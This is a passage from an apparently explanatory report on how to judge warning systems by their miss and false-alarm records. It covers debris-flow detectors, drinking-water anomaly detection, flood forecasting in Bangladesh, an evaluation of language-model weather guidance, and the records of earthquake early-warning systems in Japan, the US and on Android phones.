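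The best model, TabPFN, had a threat score of 0.637. The threat score is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so it excludes the many easy cases in which the model correctly predicted no debris flow. If misses and false alarms were equally common, TabPFN would have caught about 260 of the 334 debris flows, missed about 74 and raised about 74 false alarms.

Even this careful test is probably easier than real use. The 1,550 records come from only 34 fires and 244 storms, and neighbouring basins tend to have similar values. The divisions balanced the share of debris flows but, as Ledingham and colleagues describe them, did not keep each fire's basins together. A model could therefore be trained on one basin and tested on its neighbour in the same storm, whereas a warning service has to deal with new fires.

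The models also used the storm's total rainfall, which is known only after the storm ends. That total and short bursts of intense rain were the inputs they relied on most. A warning issued beforehand would have to use a rainfall forecast, which adds its own errors.

Tuning on the test data can do more damage than either of these. Suppose a team tries 20 settings on a test with 25 events, and every setting would detect 80 percent of events in the long run. If the results were independent, at least one setting would have an 87 percent chance of detecting 23 or more of the 25. The team could then report a detection rate of 92 percent or better for a setting that is no better than the other 19. Settings of one detector usually make similar mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it always makes the detector look better than it is. Ledingham and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings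 within the training data and leaving each test part untouched until the end.

### Anomaly detectors in drinking water

Deliberate contamination of drinking water is so rare that developers have almost no examples to train on. Utilities therefore monitor for it with anomaly detectors, which analyse readings of chlorine, acidity, cloudiness and other properties from sensors in the pipes.

In its *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013), the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency tested five event detection programs, submitted voluntarily by their developers, on data from water utilities with simulated contamination added. No program was best overall. How well a program detected contamination depended strongly on how much the water quality at each station normally varied. Changing the settings to reduce invalid alerts generally also made a program less sensitive, as signal detection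 theory predicts.

One of the five, CANARY, also ran in Cincinnati's water system from January 2008 to June 2010. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) describes the results at 15 stations. CANARY alerted control-room staff, who investigated before anyone considered a public warning. It produced 154 alerts in the first month and 19 in the last, after engineers had improved the sensors and the software.

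The agency then ran the final version of CANARY on the recordings, and it averaged 15 alerts a month over the last six months. The utility had been adjusting the settings during the same trial, so this rerun may partly test them on the data used to tune them. It still gives a useful estimate of the workload, which the staff found sustainable. Their median investigation took 4.5 minutes.

Reviewers identified 49 real incidents of unusual water quality, and CANARY detected 69 percent of them. About 95 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A utility can tolerate that rate if a chemist can check each alert in a few minutes, but it would be hard to defend if the public were told to stop drinking the water after every alert.

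None of the 49 incidents was contamination, so the trial could not measure how often CANARY misses the hazard it was there to detect. The agency instead simulated 2,015 contaminations. In 737 of them, enough of the contaminant reached a station to be detectable. CANARY raised an alert in 643 of those, which is 87 percent of the detectable cases and 32 percent of all cases. Most of the undetectable contaminations stayed in isolated parts of the network, where they would do limited harm. CANARY detected none of the contaminations with one toxic chemical, although the sensors should in principle have been able to register it.

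Cincinnati's monitoring system worked only 81.7 percent of the time. The largest cause of downtime by far was the detection software, which was unavailable for 3,795 hours, including time when staff had switched it off for maintenance or troubleshooting. A replay test on complete data would not count a contamination during those hours as a miss.

### Perfect scores at the Illgraben

A team led by Fabian Walter of ETH Zurich built a learned detector at the Illgraben, the Swiss catchment whose fixed-threshold alarm Sättele analysed. Its seismometers stand outside the channel and can pick up a debris flow while it is still high in the catchment. The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a stretch of ground vibration is a debris flow. According to the ETH Board's *AI provides debris flow warnings*, the team trained it on 22 earlier events, and it had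 to distinguish debris flows from herds of cows, construction sites and traffic.

*Machine Learning Improves Debris Flow Warning* (2021) reports that the detector caught all 13 confirmed events in the 2020 data, mostly debris flows but also some smaller floods, and gave no false alarms. According to the conference abstract *Can Machine Learning improve Debris Flow Warning?*, this was a three-month test on real-time data. That makes it stronger evidence than a test on recorded data, because nobody could tune the detector to events that had not happened yet.

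The test is still small. A detector that misses one event in five would have about a 5 percent chance of catching 13 in a row, as would one that averages one false alarm a month of going three months without any. The record therefore rules out a bad detector but is too short to distinguish a good one from an excellent one. In Sättele's model, the existing alarm had a detection rate of 99.5 percent, which left little room to improve accuracy. The gain was in warning time, with at least 20 minutes more than the 5 to 15 minutes the existing system gives.

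In *Enhancing debris flow warning via machine learning feature reduction and model selection*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that six measurements of the seismic signal worked about as well as the 70 or more in earlier models. They also tried a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads the signal as a sequence instead of judging each stretch separately. It classified stretches of signal no better than the tree models did, but it gave fewer false warnings.

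The reason may be how the errors are grouped. Ten misjudged stretches in a row might cause one false alarm, while ten scattered ones could cause ten, so accuracy per stretch is a poor substitute for counting the alerts.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debris Flow Early Warning Using the Patch Fourier Transformer*, tested another kind of neural network on 12 Illgraben events. The network gave 24 minutes to 2 hours of warning, again without false alarms. This second perfect score adds less evidence than it seems to, because both tests come from one valley and may share some events.

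*An operational Early Warning Decision Framework For Debris Flow Integrating Rainfall Thresholds* (Chu and Chao, 2026) combines a fixed rule with a learned classifier in southern Taiwan. Rainfall must pass a threshold, based on 46 past debris flows, before the system checks seismic signals for an actual flow. Chu and Chao tried the system during Typhoon Fung-wong in November 2025, when only one of six stations recorded enough rain to pass the threshold. The system issued its warning and then verified the event. If that gauge had been broken, the rule might never have started the seismic check, however good the classifier was.

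### Seventy-seven dates in Bangladesh

In the haor wetlands of northeast Bangladesh, flash floods can destroy a family's rice crop just before harvest. The area covers about 8,000 square kilometres but has fewer than twelve working river gauges, so *HaorFloodAlert* (Koli, Jely and colleagues, 2026) forecasts floods mostly from satellite radar, rainfall data, weather forecasts and soil moisture estimates. It averages the probabilities from two models made of decision trees.

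The main test used 77 dates from 2014 to 2024. For each date, the team trained the models on the other 76 and made predictions for the one left out.

| | Flood | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Flood predicted** | 29 | 4 |
| **No flood predicted** | 3 | 41 |

The models missed 9 percent of the floods. Of the alarms they raised, 12 percent were false, and they raised alarms on 9 percent of the dates without floods. They were right on 70 dates, a real improvement on the 58 that a simple rainfall threshold got right. With only 32 floods, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 percent.

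The false-alarm ratio is unlikely to hold in daily use, because 42 percent of the test dates were flood days. If the system ran for 100 days, 5 of them flood days, with the same miss rate and false-positive rate, it would correctly flag 4 or 5 flood days and wrongly flag 8 or 9 dry ones, a false-alarm ratio of about 65 percent. The real figure depends on whether ordinary dry days are easier to recognise than the dry dates in the test.

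When Koli and colleagues trained on only 60 percent of the dates, average accuracy fell from 91 to 81 percent. They attribute the drop to the smaller training set, which is plausible, but it also shows how much the result depends on a few dozen events. Adding slightly altered copies of the training records raised the number of correct predictions from 66 to 70. If the team chose the amount of alteration because of that improvement, the gain is partly due to tuning. The team also left out dates with no radar image within nine days, which is reasonable when fitting a model, but farmers still need a forecast on those days.

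The team found and removed one serious shortcut. Raw air temperature had a correlation of 0.57 with flooding, largely because both follow the seasons, so a model could score well by learning the time of year. They replaced temperature with its difference from the monthly average, which almost eliminated the correlation.

They also rejected an LSTM that scored 100 percent on an earlier version of the data, calling the score a sign of memorisation. They were right to be suspicious, but memorisation alone wouldn't explain a perfect score on events the model had not seen. Some input may have revealed the answer, as the calendar could have.

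HaorFloodAlert then ran live for ten days in May and June 2026. It rated the risk "high" on May 26, a day before the river rose to within 23 centimetres of its danger level, and again on June 2, about three days before the river came within 6 centimetres. The team counts eight of the ten days as clearly consistent with the gauge. But the river never reached the danger level, so both "high" alerts would be false alarms under a criterion that requires it to. On May 28 the forecast flood probability dropped to 4.4 percent while the water was still high, which a farmer could have taken as an all-clear. The probability dropped because the models responded to a forecast of less rain faster than the river did.

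The live system also differs from the one in the main test. It can add up to 30 percentage points to the flood probability when the upstream river is high or conditions are getting worse. It also sends a text message at 40 percent, while the test counted a flood as predicted at 50 percent. With both changes, the system should catch more floods and send more false alarms, so the error rates in the table don't apply to the messages people would get. The team says deployment needs human review of borderline cases.

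### Language models that relay alerts

People also ask AI assistants built on large language models about the weather. These assistants don't detect hazards themselves, but a user who gets a calm answer during an official warning has in effect missed the alert. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured how often assistants give such answers by replaying real alerts from the U.S. National Weather Service.

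The test used 69 cases with an active alert and 32 quiet cases, logged over several days in October 2026 and saved with their locations and the conditions at the time. Each case was run through a preparedness assistant that used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The runs varied whether the model got the alerts and what instructions came with them. An answer counted as "false reassurance" if it denied an alert or a hazard while an official alert was active. On quiet days, any severity rating above "none" counted as a false alarm.

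| What the model got | False reassurance | False alarms on quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with the product's own instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, with neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, with neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, with an instruction to say so | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |

Giving the model the alerts removed false reassurance. Telling it to admit that it couldn't see them did not help, and the small increase in false reassurance, from 26 to 31, could be chance. The reassuring answers described conditions as calm or said there was no immediate threat, but none stated outright that there was no alert.

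The number of false alarms depends heavily on the rating used as the threshold. If only ratings of "moderate" or higher count, the model with alerts and neutral instructions raised 1 false alarm on the 32 quiet days instead of 28. By the same criterion, the model without alerts raised 15 with either set of instructions. The alerts therefore helped on quiet days too, by preventing the more serious false alarms.

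The study shows how a replay can mislead the person running it. In a pilot with 16 cases, the instruction to admit the gap seemed to eliminate false reassurance. An automatic text search later suggested that the instruction cut the rate of false reassurance from 22 to 6 percent. When Fadurudeen read and labelled every answer, he found no benefit, because the search had found only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring answers. An early version of the data also contained ten tsunami warnings that were test messages. The assistant did not filter out such messages, so it could have presented one to a user as real.

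His own labels also have limits. He built the assistant and labelled the answers alone. A first pass put the product's false-reassurance rate at 9 percent, and he then wrote the final categories, which reduced it to zero. The computer that logged the alerts was asleep for 77 percent of the period, so brief warnings are probably underrepresented, and the set contains almost no tornado alerts. The zeros in the first column are therefore weak evidence about the most urgent cases.

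### Four kinds of drift

Even a fair test measures a detector's accuracy at only one time and place. Drift is a change in the sensors, surroundings, hazard or software that makes the detector's past accuracy a poor guide to its present accuracy.

The hourly detector from the rare-event example, which raised about 0.9 false alarms a year, shows how sensitive a fixed threshold can be. We again assume that the scores follow bell curves, and we measure them in standard deviations of the harmless scores.

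| Change, with the threshold left alone | False alarms a year | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 5% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 5.6 | 2% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 29 | 0.4% |
| Harmless scores spread 20% wider | 8.5 | 5% |
| Sensor loses 20% of its sensitivity | 0.01 | 24% |

A rise of half a standard deviation would be hard to see on a chart of the readings, but it multiplies false alarms by more than six. The fault in the last row, a sensor that has lost a fifth of its sensitivity, is more dangerous. The detector seems to have improved because it produces almost no false alarms, but its miss rate has risen from 5 to 24 percent.

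Real noise rarely follows a bell curve exactly, and when extreme readings are more common than the curve predicts, the multipliers are often smaller. Sättele's distributions for geophone 2 at the Illgraben give a more realistic case. At a threshold of 200 impulses per second, 0.15 percent of harmless days would have an alarm. If every harmless reading became four times as large, which is a much bigger change in the noise than the half step in the table, the figure would be 2.2 percent, about 15 times as many false alarms.

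Sensor stations can fail outright as well as degrade gradually. During a flash flood in the haor region in 2017, three of the nearest upstream gauges were out of order. Flow-Alert, an open-source debris-flow detector related to the Illgraben work, originally needed data from three seismic stations. One was unavailable during two debris flows in October 2019, so the developers could not use those events for training. According to Helmholtz's *Flow-Alert*, the latest version works with a single station. This removes the problem but leaves no second station to compare with if the first is faulty.

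A new road or construction site can change the background vibration without changing the hazard. Moving a detector to another valley changes all of its surroundings at once, so tests at new sites show the same problem in a more severe form. In *Similarity and Diversity of Debris Flow Footprints in Seismic Records*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected seismic records of more than 70 debris flows from nine catchments in Europe, China and the United States. They note that differences in geology, flows and instruments make it hard to move a detector without major adjustments to its settings. They tested a detector trained in advance on this collection, but still expect to set warning thresholds separately for each site.

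Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *An Optimized Random Forest Model for Debris-Flow Event Detection from Seismic Signals*. They report that a trained random forest distinguished debris flows from noise at a gully in southeastern Tibet. On their main test it had an accuracy of 96.25 percent and an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 0.9714. If the F1 score refers to debris flows, these numbers imply that about two thirds of the test signals were debris flows. In continuous monitoring nearly every signal is harmless, so neither number shows how many false alarms to expect. This is encouraging, but results from one more gully aren't enough to show whether such detectors transfer to new sites in general. Transfer matters because, according to Walter, who led the Illgraben team, training data like the Illgraben's are almost never available elsewhere.

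The hazard itself may change: floods may come earlier in the year, or fires may burn in places with different soils. The wildfire data that Ledingham and colleagues used end in 2013, and 61 percent of the records come from southern California. A model fitted to these records could be accurate in southern California but much less accurate after a fire in another climate.

Models made of decision trees, such as HaorFloodAlert, have particular difficulty with record-breaking events. Each tree splits the data at values that occurred in training. If the wettest week in training had 300 millimetres of rain, the trees treat a week with 600 millimetres the same, other things being equal. This may do little harm to a yes-or-no alert, since the model probably predicts a flood in both cases. It matters more if the system must also estimate how deep the water will be or how far from the river people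 should go.

A software update can change a detector's error rates even if the conditions it monitors stay the same. Version 1.3 of Flow-Alert changed the number of stations and how the developers date the events in the training data, cut the number of signal measurements from more than 70 to 12, and added a new layer to the neural network. Any of these changes could be an improvement, but results for an earlier version no longer apply.

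The effects of a small edit to a language model's instructions can be hard to predict, so each edit needs to be tested on recorded data. Fadurudeen added one sentence to the neutral instructions, telling the model what to do if there were no alerts, and false alarms on quiet days fell from 28 to 10 out of 32. Removing the same sentence from the product's longer instructions raised them only from 0 to 1.

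### Detecting and correcting drift

An increase in missed events can stay hidden for years, whereas an increase in false alarms is usually easy to notice because people complain. Suppose drift has raised a detector's miss rate from 5 to 25 percent. At the Illgraben, with 13 events in a summer, the chance of a summer without a miss would be about 2 percent, so the operators would probably find out. The haor test set has 32 flood dates in 11 years, or about three a year, so the chance of a year without a miss would be about 42 percent. For a hazard that occurs once a decade, the detector would have a 75 percent chance of detecting the next event, and its operators may then take the success as proof that nothing is wrong.

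They also need another way to know that an event happened. The Taiwanese system compares seismic signals with time-lapse camera images. Without a camera or a witness, a debris flow that triggers no alarm and reaches no road may go unrecorded, so the miss rate will seem lower than it is.

Operators can instead monitor the harmless readings, which are plentiful. In the hourly example, the alert threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above the average, but harmless readings score above 2 standard deviations about 17 times a month. If all scores rise by 0.5, that count rises to about 49. If the sensor loses 20 percent of its sensitivity, the count falls to between 4 and 5. Either change would show up within a month or two, long before it could be detected from the number of real alerts. Storms and traffic cause clusters of high readings, so the comparison needs more data, preferably from the same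 season in an earlier year.

This method can detect changes in the sensors and their surroundings, but not in the hazard itself. If debris flows start to produce weaker signals, the readings on quiet days stay the same. A partial remedy is to add recorded or simulated events to current background data and check whether the detector still finds them, much as the Environmental Protection Agency did with contaminated water. The reliability of a simulated test depends on how realistic the simulation is. Small, harmless events are also useful because they are more common than dangerous ones and test the whole system, from sensor to software.

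Once operators have found drift, the simplest correction is to recalibrate, which means changing the threshold or the way the software converts scores into probabilities. This works well if the scores for events and noise have changed in the same way. If a sensor has lost 20 percent of its sensitivity, for example, lowering the threshold by 20 percent restores the original error rates. But if the scores for background noise have risen by one standard deviation while those for real events have stayed the same, raising the threshold enough to restore the old false-alarm rate would increase a miss rate of 5 percent to 26 percent. Changing the threshold cannot fix this because the detector has become worse at separating events from noise.

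Retraining a detector on recent data can correct for drift if there are enough recent events, but those events can then no longer be used to test it fairly. For example, Flow-Alert's training data now includes the two debris flows of October 2019. At a site with only a few events a year, developers have to choose between training on the latest event and keeping it for testing. Cross-validation eases the problem, but the model they finally install has usually been trained on all the data.

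Before switching to a new version of a detector, operators can run it alongside the old one. The new version receives live data and records the alerts it would have issued, while the old version continues to warn the public. This exposes the new version to gaps, delays and faulty readings that a cleaned archive may not contain. Operators can also focus their review on the moments when the two versions disagree, which are a small part of the recording.

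The parallel run's length should depend on which error it is meant to detect. ShakeAlert's managers test changes on live data for at least two weeks. In its first four years, the system estimated magnitudes of 4.5 or more for 95 events, an average of about one every two weeks, and many two-week periods had none. A two-week run can therefore reveal crashes and some false triggers from everyday noise, but the managers still depend almost entirely on the archive of about 200 recordings for evidence about missed earthquakes.

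## Performance records of systems in use

Tests that replay archived earthquakes usually leave out broken stations, slow phone networks and earthquakes unlike any in the archive. All of these affect a system's operating record. Japan's record now covers more than 18 years of public earthquake warnings.

### Japan since 2007

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued 298 public earthquake warnings from October 2007 to March 2024, according to its yearly review, *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024). Of these, 60 (20 percent) were false. In the same period, 257 earthquakes reached the warning level, and 92 of them (36 percent) got no warning.

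The 20 percent figure depends on a lenient criterion. The agency warns the public when it forecasts shaking of intensity 5-lower, which can knock dishes off shelves, but it counts a warning as false only if the strongest shaking recorded is below 4, the next level down. If a correct warning required shaking of at least 5-lower, 133 of the 298 warnings, or 45 percent, would be false, because only 165 of the earthquakes with warnings reached that level.

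This subtraction assumes one warning per earthquake, but fiscal 2023, which ran from April 2023 to March 2024, had two exceptions. On May 5, 2023, the software issued two warnings three seconds apart for one earthquake, because a tiny earthquake just before it had disrupted the calculation. On January 1, 2024, one warning covered both the magnitude 7.6 Noto earthquake and another strong earthquake two minutes later. These exceptions cancel out, and checking the agency's list earthquake by earthquake also gives 15 false warnings out of 39. In 2011 the software often merged simultaneous earthquakes, so more warnings may have covered two strong earthquakes, and the 45 percent share of false warnings could be slightly too low.

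The lenient criterion is partly justified. Once the software forecasts 5-lower anywhere, the warning also goes to areas where it forecasts only 4, and people there who feel shaking of 4 got what the agency forecast. But a single strong reading makes the whole warning count as correct. The warning for a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Noto in June 2024 counts as a success because shaking reached 5-upper. According to the agency's review of that warning, *令和６年６月３日06時31分の石川県能登地方の地震に対する緊急地震速報の検証* (2024), the software had estimated the magnitude at 7.4 and forecast shaking of 4 or more in 56 areas across 26 prefectures. Only three areas recorded shaking that strong. Noguchi, in *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応*, explains that the software had briefly placed the earthquake in Toyama Bay and so included the larger S-waves in a calculation meant for P-waves.

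The table shows the record by fiscal year. Its last row comes from the agency's lists for the two following calendar years, *令和６年（2024年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2024) and *令和７年（2025年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025).

| Period | Warnings | Shaking stayed below 4 (false) | Shaking stayed below 5-lower | Earthquakes at 5-lower or above | Of these, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 14 | 1 (7%) | 5 (36%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
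| 2010–2012 | 118 | 48 (41%) | 67 (57%) | 94 | 43 (46%) |
| 2013–2017 | 61 | 5 (8%) | 19 (31%) | 69 | 27 (39%) |
| 2018–2023 | 105 | 6 (6%) | 42 (40%) | 79 | 16 (20%) |
| April 2024–December 2025 | 22 | 1 (5%) | 8 (36%) | 23 | 9 (39%) |

Four fifths of the false alarms date from 2010 to 2012. After the great earthquake of March 2011, aftershocks often struck different places at almost the same moment, and the software treated them as one large earthquake. The agency has changed the software many times since, and it performed much better in later aftershock sequences. Three of 30 warnings were false in the fiscal year of the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes, and one of 39 in the fiscal year of the Noto earthquake.

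The miss rate halved after March 2018, when the agency added a method called PLUM. PLUM forecasts the shaking at a place from shaking already measured nearby, without needing the earthquake's location or magnitude. It probably contributed to the improvement, though the earthquakes also differed between the two periods. By the stricter criterion, false alarms rose from 31 to 40 percent between the same periods. That rise could be chance, or the software could have caught more earthquakes partly by issuing warnings more readily.

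All three misses of fiscal 2023 were small aftershocks of the Noto earthquake, between magnitude 4.3 and 4.6, and in each case only one station recorded an intensity of 5-lower or more. For two of them the software forecast a maximum intensity of 4, and PLUM couldn't correct the forecast because it doesn't use the stations that recorded the strong shaking. The third struck amid so many other earthquakes that the software failed to detect it. PLUM missed it too because only one station exceeded its limit, and it requires more than one to protect against a single faulty instrument. The theory of voting sensors predicts that such a rule will cause misses.

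The miss rate went back up to 39 percent in 2024 and 2025, mostly because of the Tokara Islands, a remote chain south of Kyushu that had a swarm of earthquakes in the summer of 2025. Seven of the nine missed earthquakes struck near the islands. The four warnings that the software issued there came 16 to 22 seconds after the first detection, compared with a median of 6 seconds for the year's other nine. In the rest of the country, the software missed 2 of 14 earthquakes.

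Including these two years, the totals up to December 2025 are 61 false warnings out of 320 (19 percent) and 101 missed earthquakes out of 280 (still 36 percent).

The agency counts an earthquake as warned even if the warning came late. A magnitude 4.9 aftershock on January 1, 2024 reached intensity 5-lower, and the warning went out 15 seconds after the first detection. S-waves travel about 60 kilometres in that time, and an earthquake this small rarely causes strong shaking that far away. The people who needed the warning therefore probably got it too late. If late alerts count as misses, the miss rate is above 36 percent.

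A warning can also count as a success when it badly understates the shaking. According to the agency's *付録５．緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026), a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate in June 2026 produced shaking of 6-upper. The warning had forecast at most 5-lower, three steps below that.

### ShakeAlert since 2019

ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts and missed 12 earthquakes between October 17, 2019 and September 1, 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. If each alert was for a different earthquake, the miss rate was 12 out of 53, or 23 percent. The software put seven of the missed earthquakes in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of the other five. One reason for these errors is that some of the earthquakes were at the edge of the sensor network or out at sea, where the stations are all on one side.

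Lux and colleagues count seven misses for the same period. These are the three badly located earthquakes mentioned earlier and four for which the software produced no solution. The five underestimated magnitudes may explain why the two counts differ. Lux and colleagues define a miss only by place and time, so they would not count a magnitude 4.6 earthquake that the software located correctly but estimated at 4.3, even though nobody would have received an alert. Marty's count to August 2024 gave 7 percent, so ShakeAlert's published miss rate can be 7 or 23 percent, depending on the count.

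The 41 alerts were for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. The magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino on December 5, 2024, was a harder test, with few stations nearby. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report that the software produced its first estimate 15 seconds after the earthquake began, with a magnitude of 5.6 and an epicentre about 10 kilometres from the true one. That was accurate enough to trigger alerts, and about five million went to phones in California and Oregon.

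Luck contributed to this result. One station had sent a spurious signal early on, which happened to keep the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, accurate. A similar signal from another station could have moved the estimated epicentre in the wrong direction. Lux, Saunders and colleagues list the handling of such signals among the problems that the earthquake exposed.

The places with the strongest shaking had the least warning time. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* gives maximum warning times of about 10 to 40 seconds where the shaking peaked at level VI, 10 to 20 seconds at level VII, and 0 to 15 seconds at level VIII.

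### Correct alerts that arrive late or never

Those are maximum times, and a phone may receive the alert several seconds later. Because partners deliver ShakeAlert's alerts, the USGS doesn't know directly how many people got one or when. Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, used reports from the public instead. After an earthquake, people can describe the shaking in the USGS questionnaire "Did You Feel It?" and answer questions about alerts in a companion questionnaire.

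Saunders and Wald compared people's answers about six California earthquakes with the times when ShakeAlert published its messages. Many people reported less warning than those times implied, an alert that came after the shaking, or no alert at all. Saunders and Wald conclude that delivery delays are substantial and vary greatly. Late or absent alerts are missed events for the people affected, but the Congressional Research Service's count of 12 misses excludes them because ShakeAlert detected the earthquakes correctly.

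The questionnaire is voluntary, and people who expected an alert but didn't get one may be more likely to fill it in. The answers are good evidence that delivery fails fairly often, but weaker evidence of how often. Saunders and Wald also found that an accurate magnitude estimate didn't always mean an accurate forecast of the shaking. A review that checks only magnitudes could therefore rate an alert as good when it went to the wrong area.

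Japan directly tests part of its alert delivery chain. J-Alert is a national system that sends emergency messages to municipalities, whose equipment then broadcasts them automatically, for example over outdoor loudspeakers. In a test on February 6, 2026, 8 of the 1,727 participating municipalities could not pass the message on to residents, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *令和７年度全国瞬時警報システム全国一斉情報伝達試験の結果等について* (2026). In all eight, the message reached the receiver, but equipment beyond it failed.

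The 0.5 percent failure rate is much lower than the 36 percent detection miss rate, but it comes from tests whose dates the government publishes in advance, so municipalities have time to check their equipment. The tests also take place on normal days, with the power on, and don't measure how many residents hear the broadcast.

### Google's phone network

A phone's accelerometer is much less precise than a seismometer. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on Google's earthquake alert system, explains that the system compensates by using many phones. It relies on agreement among them, so one phone falling off a table has no influence.

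A vote among phones offers less protection against false alarms when something other than an earthquake shakes many of them at once. Thunderstorms and a mass notification caused Google's three known false alerts this way. Live Science counted three false alerts out of 1,279, a ratio of only 0.2 percent, but that figure does not reflect badly underestimated magnitudes, as in Türkiye in February 2023.

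*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest figures for the Android system's first three years. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them, because it alerts people only to earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher. It sent an average of 18 million alerts a month, or roughly 300,000 for each earthquake that led to an alert.

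They also report that 85 percent of the people who received an alert felt shaking. News accounts differ on what this percentage refers to, possibly because two results share the number. In his own article on the system, Stogaitis reports that 85 percent of more than 1.5 million respondents found the alerts "very helpful", which measures opinion rather than accuracy.

If 85 percent felt shaking, about 15 percent did not, and to them the alert was false. That share is more than 60 times the false-alarm ratio based on earthquakes. Both figures can be right because an alert for a real earthquake usually reaches some people too far away to feel it.

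In the same feedback, 36 percent of those who received an alert got it before the shaking, 28 percent during it and 23 percent after it. (These add up to slightly more than 85 percent, perhaps because they come from separate questions.) Among people who gave a time, only about 41 percent got the alert before the shaking. An alert during the shaking can still help, because the strongest waves may not have arrived, but one that comes afterwards cannot. Mousavi notes that the survey goes only to people who received an alert, so it leaves out anyone the system missed.

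The system did much better in the Türkiye earthquake of April 2025. According to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, the median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, and the phones detected the earthquake sooner than traditional stations did, even though the earthquake began under the sea. But Istanbul and its surroundings have unusually many phones, and many of the people alerted lived far enough from the earthquake to have plenty of time. The paper also reports that the system missed nearly everyone who should have received the stronger alarm.

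Google has also improved the software. According to Stogaitis, the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. An average over the whole period therefore probably understates how well the latest version estimates magnitude. The record also excludes the west coast of the United States, where Android phones deliver ShakeAlert's alerts instead.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

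No person approves an alert before issue in any of the three systems. In most other respects their records measure different things.

| System and period | An alert is false if | False alerts | An event is missed if | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, October 2007–December 2025 | no station records shaking of 4 | 61 of 320 (19%) | shaking reaches 5-lower and the agency issues no warning | 101 of 280 (36%) |
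| Japan, stricter criterion | no station records shaking of 5-lower | 141 of 320 (44%) | as above | as above |
| ShakeAlert, October 2019–September 2023 | the catalogue has no earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds | 7 of 95 (7%) | an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more brings no public alert | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| Google, up to March 2024 | there was no earthquake | 3 of 1,279 (0.2%) | a person in the shaken area gets no alert in time | 9% of people, in the April 2025 Türkiye earthquake only |

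Japan's false-alarm ratio appears to be about 80 times Google's, but most of the difference could come from their different criteria for a false alarm. Many of Japan's false alarms began with real earthquakes that the software merged or overestimated, and those alerts would be correct by Google's criterion. Many of ShakeAlert's 41 alerts would probably count as false by Japan's criterion, because "light" shaking on the American scale is weaker than 4 on the Japanese scale.

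The miss rates are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Japan's software has to forecast how hard the ground will shake, and a small earthquake directly under a town can exceed the threshold at a single station. ShakeAlert's count depends on magnitude, which is usually easier to estimate. Google's figure is based on the number of people rather than earthquakes, so one large earthquake near a city can outweigh hundreds of others.

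Chance also affects the comparison, because ShakeAlert's record covers only 53 earthquakes. Its long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 36 percent. Japan's range is 31 to 42 percent, so the two overlap even before allowing for the different criteria.

Comparing one system's results over time is safer than comparing different systems, provided that the criterion stays the same. The large fall in Japan's false alarms after 2012 has a known cause and continued through two later aftershock sequences, so it is better evidence of progress than any difference between rows of the table.

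### Rare earthquakes and self-assessment

Most earthquakes in all these records are moderate because strong ones are much rarer. Even in Japan, only eight earthquakes reached intensity 6-lower or higher between April 2023 and December 2025. The software missed two of them, both fairly small and with strong shaking in few places. One more miss would have raised the miss rate for this group from 25 to 38 percent.

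ShakeAlert has never operated during a magnitude 9 earthquake on the fault off the Pacific Northwest, the kind that most worries planners there, so its record for 2019 to 2023 could not show how it would perform in one. *A population-based performance evaluation of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system* (2024) simulated several such earthquakes and found large regions with late or missed alerts for people whose alert thresholds were shaking of intensity IV or V. The software underestimated the magnitude, which made the alert area too small, and its updates came too slowly to correct this in time.

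The study also tested a simple remedy, alerting the whole region as soon as the software detects an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more along the coast. Under suitable conditions, this might eliminate late and missed alerts everywhere except near the epicentre. The main risk is that the software overestimates a magnitude 7 earthquake off northern California and unnecessarily alerts the entire Northwest. Years may pass before an earthquake shows whether either outcome occurs in practice.

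The operators also write most of these assessments themselves and choose the measures. The Japan Meteorological Agency set itself a target that at most 8 percent of forecasts would be too high or too low. In its yearly self-evaluation, *気象庁業務評価レポート* (2026), it reported 1.9 percent for fiscal 2025, gave itself the top grade, and wrote that accuracy had stayed high all year despite the Tokara swarm. Between April and December of that fiscal year, the software missed 7 of the 13 earthquakes that reached the warning level.

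These figures are compatible because the agency's accuracy score accepts any forecast within one step of the recorded shaking. A forecast of 4 counts as accurate when the shaking reaches 5-lower, although the public gets no warning. Two of the Tokara misses were of this kind. In fiscal 2024, the year before, none of the 11 warnings was false by the agency's criterion and only 2 of 10 earthquakes were missed, but the accuracy score fell to 72 percent, the lowest in five years. The huge area warned in June 2024 accounts for much of that fall.

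The agency consults an outside panel on its evaluation. In one comment in March 2026, the panel questioned whether it was enough for the responsible department to be satisfied with its own grade.

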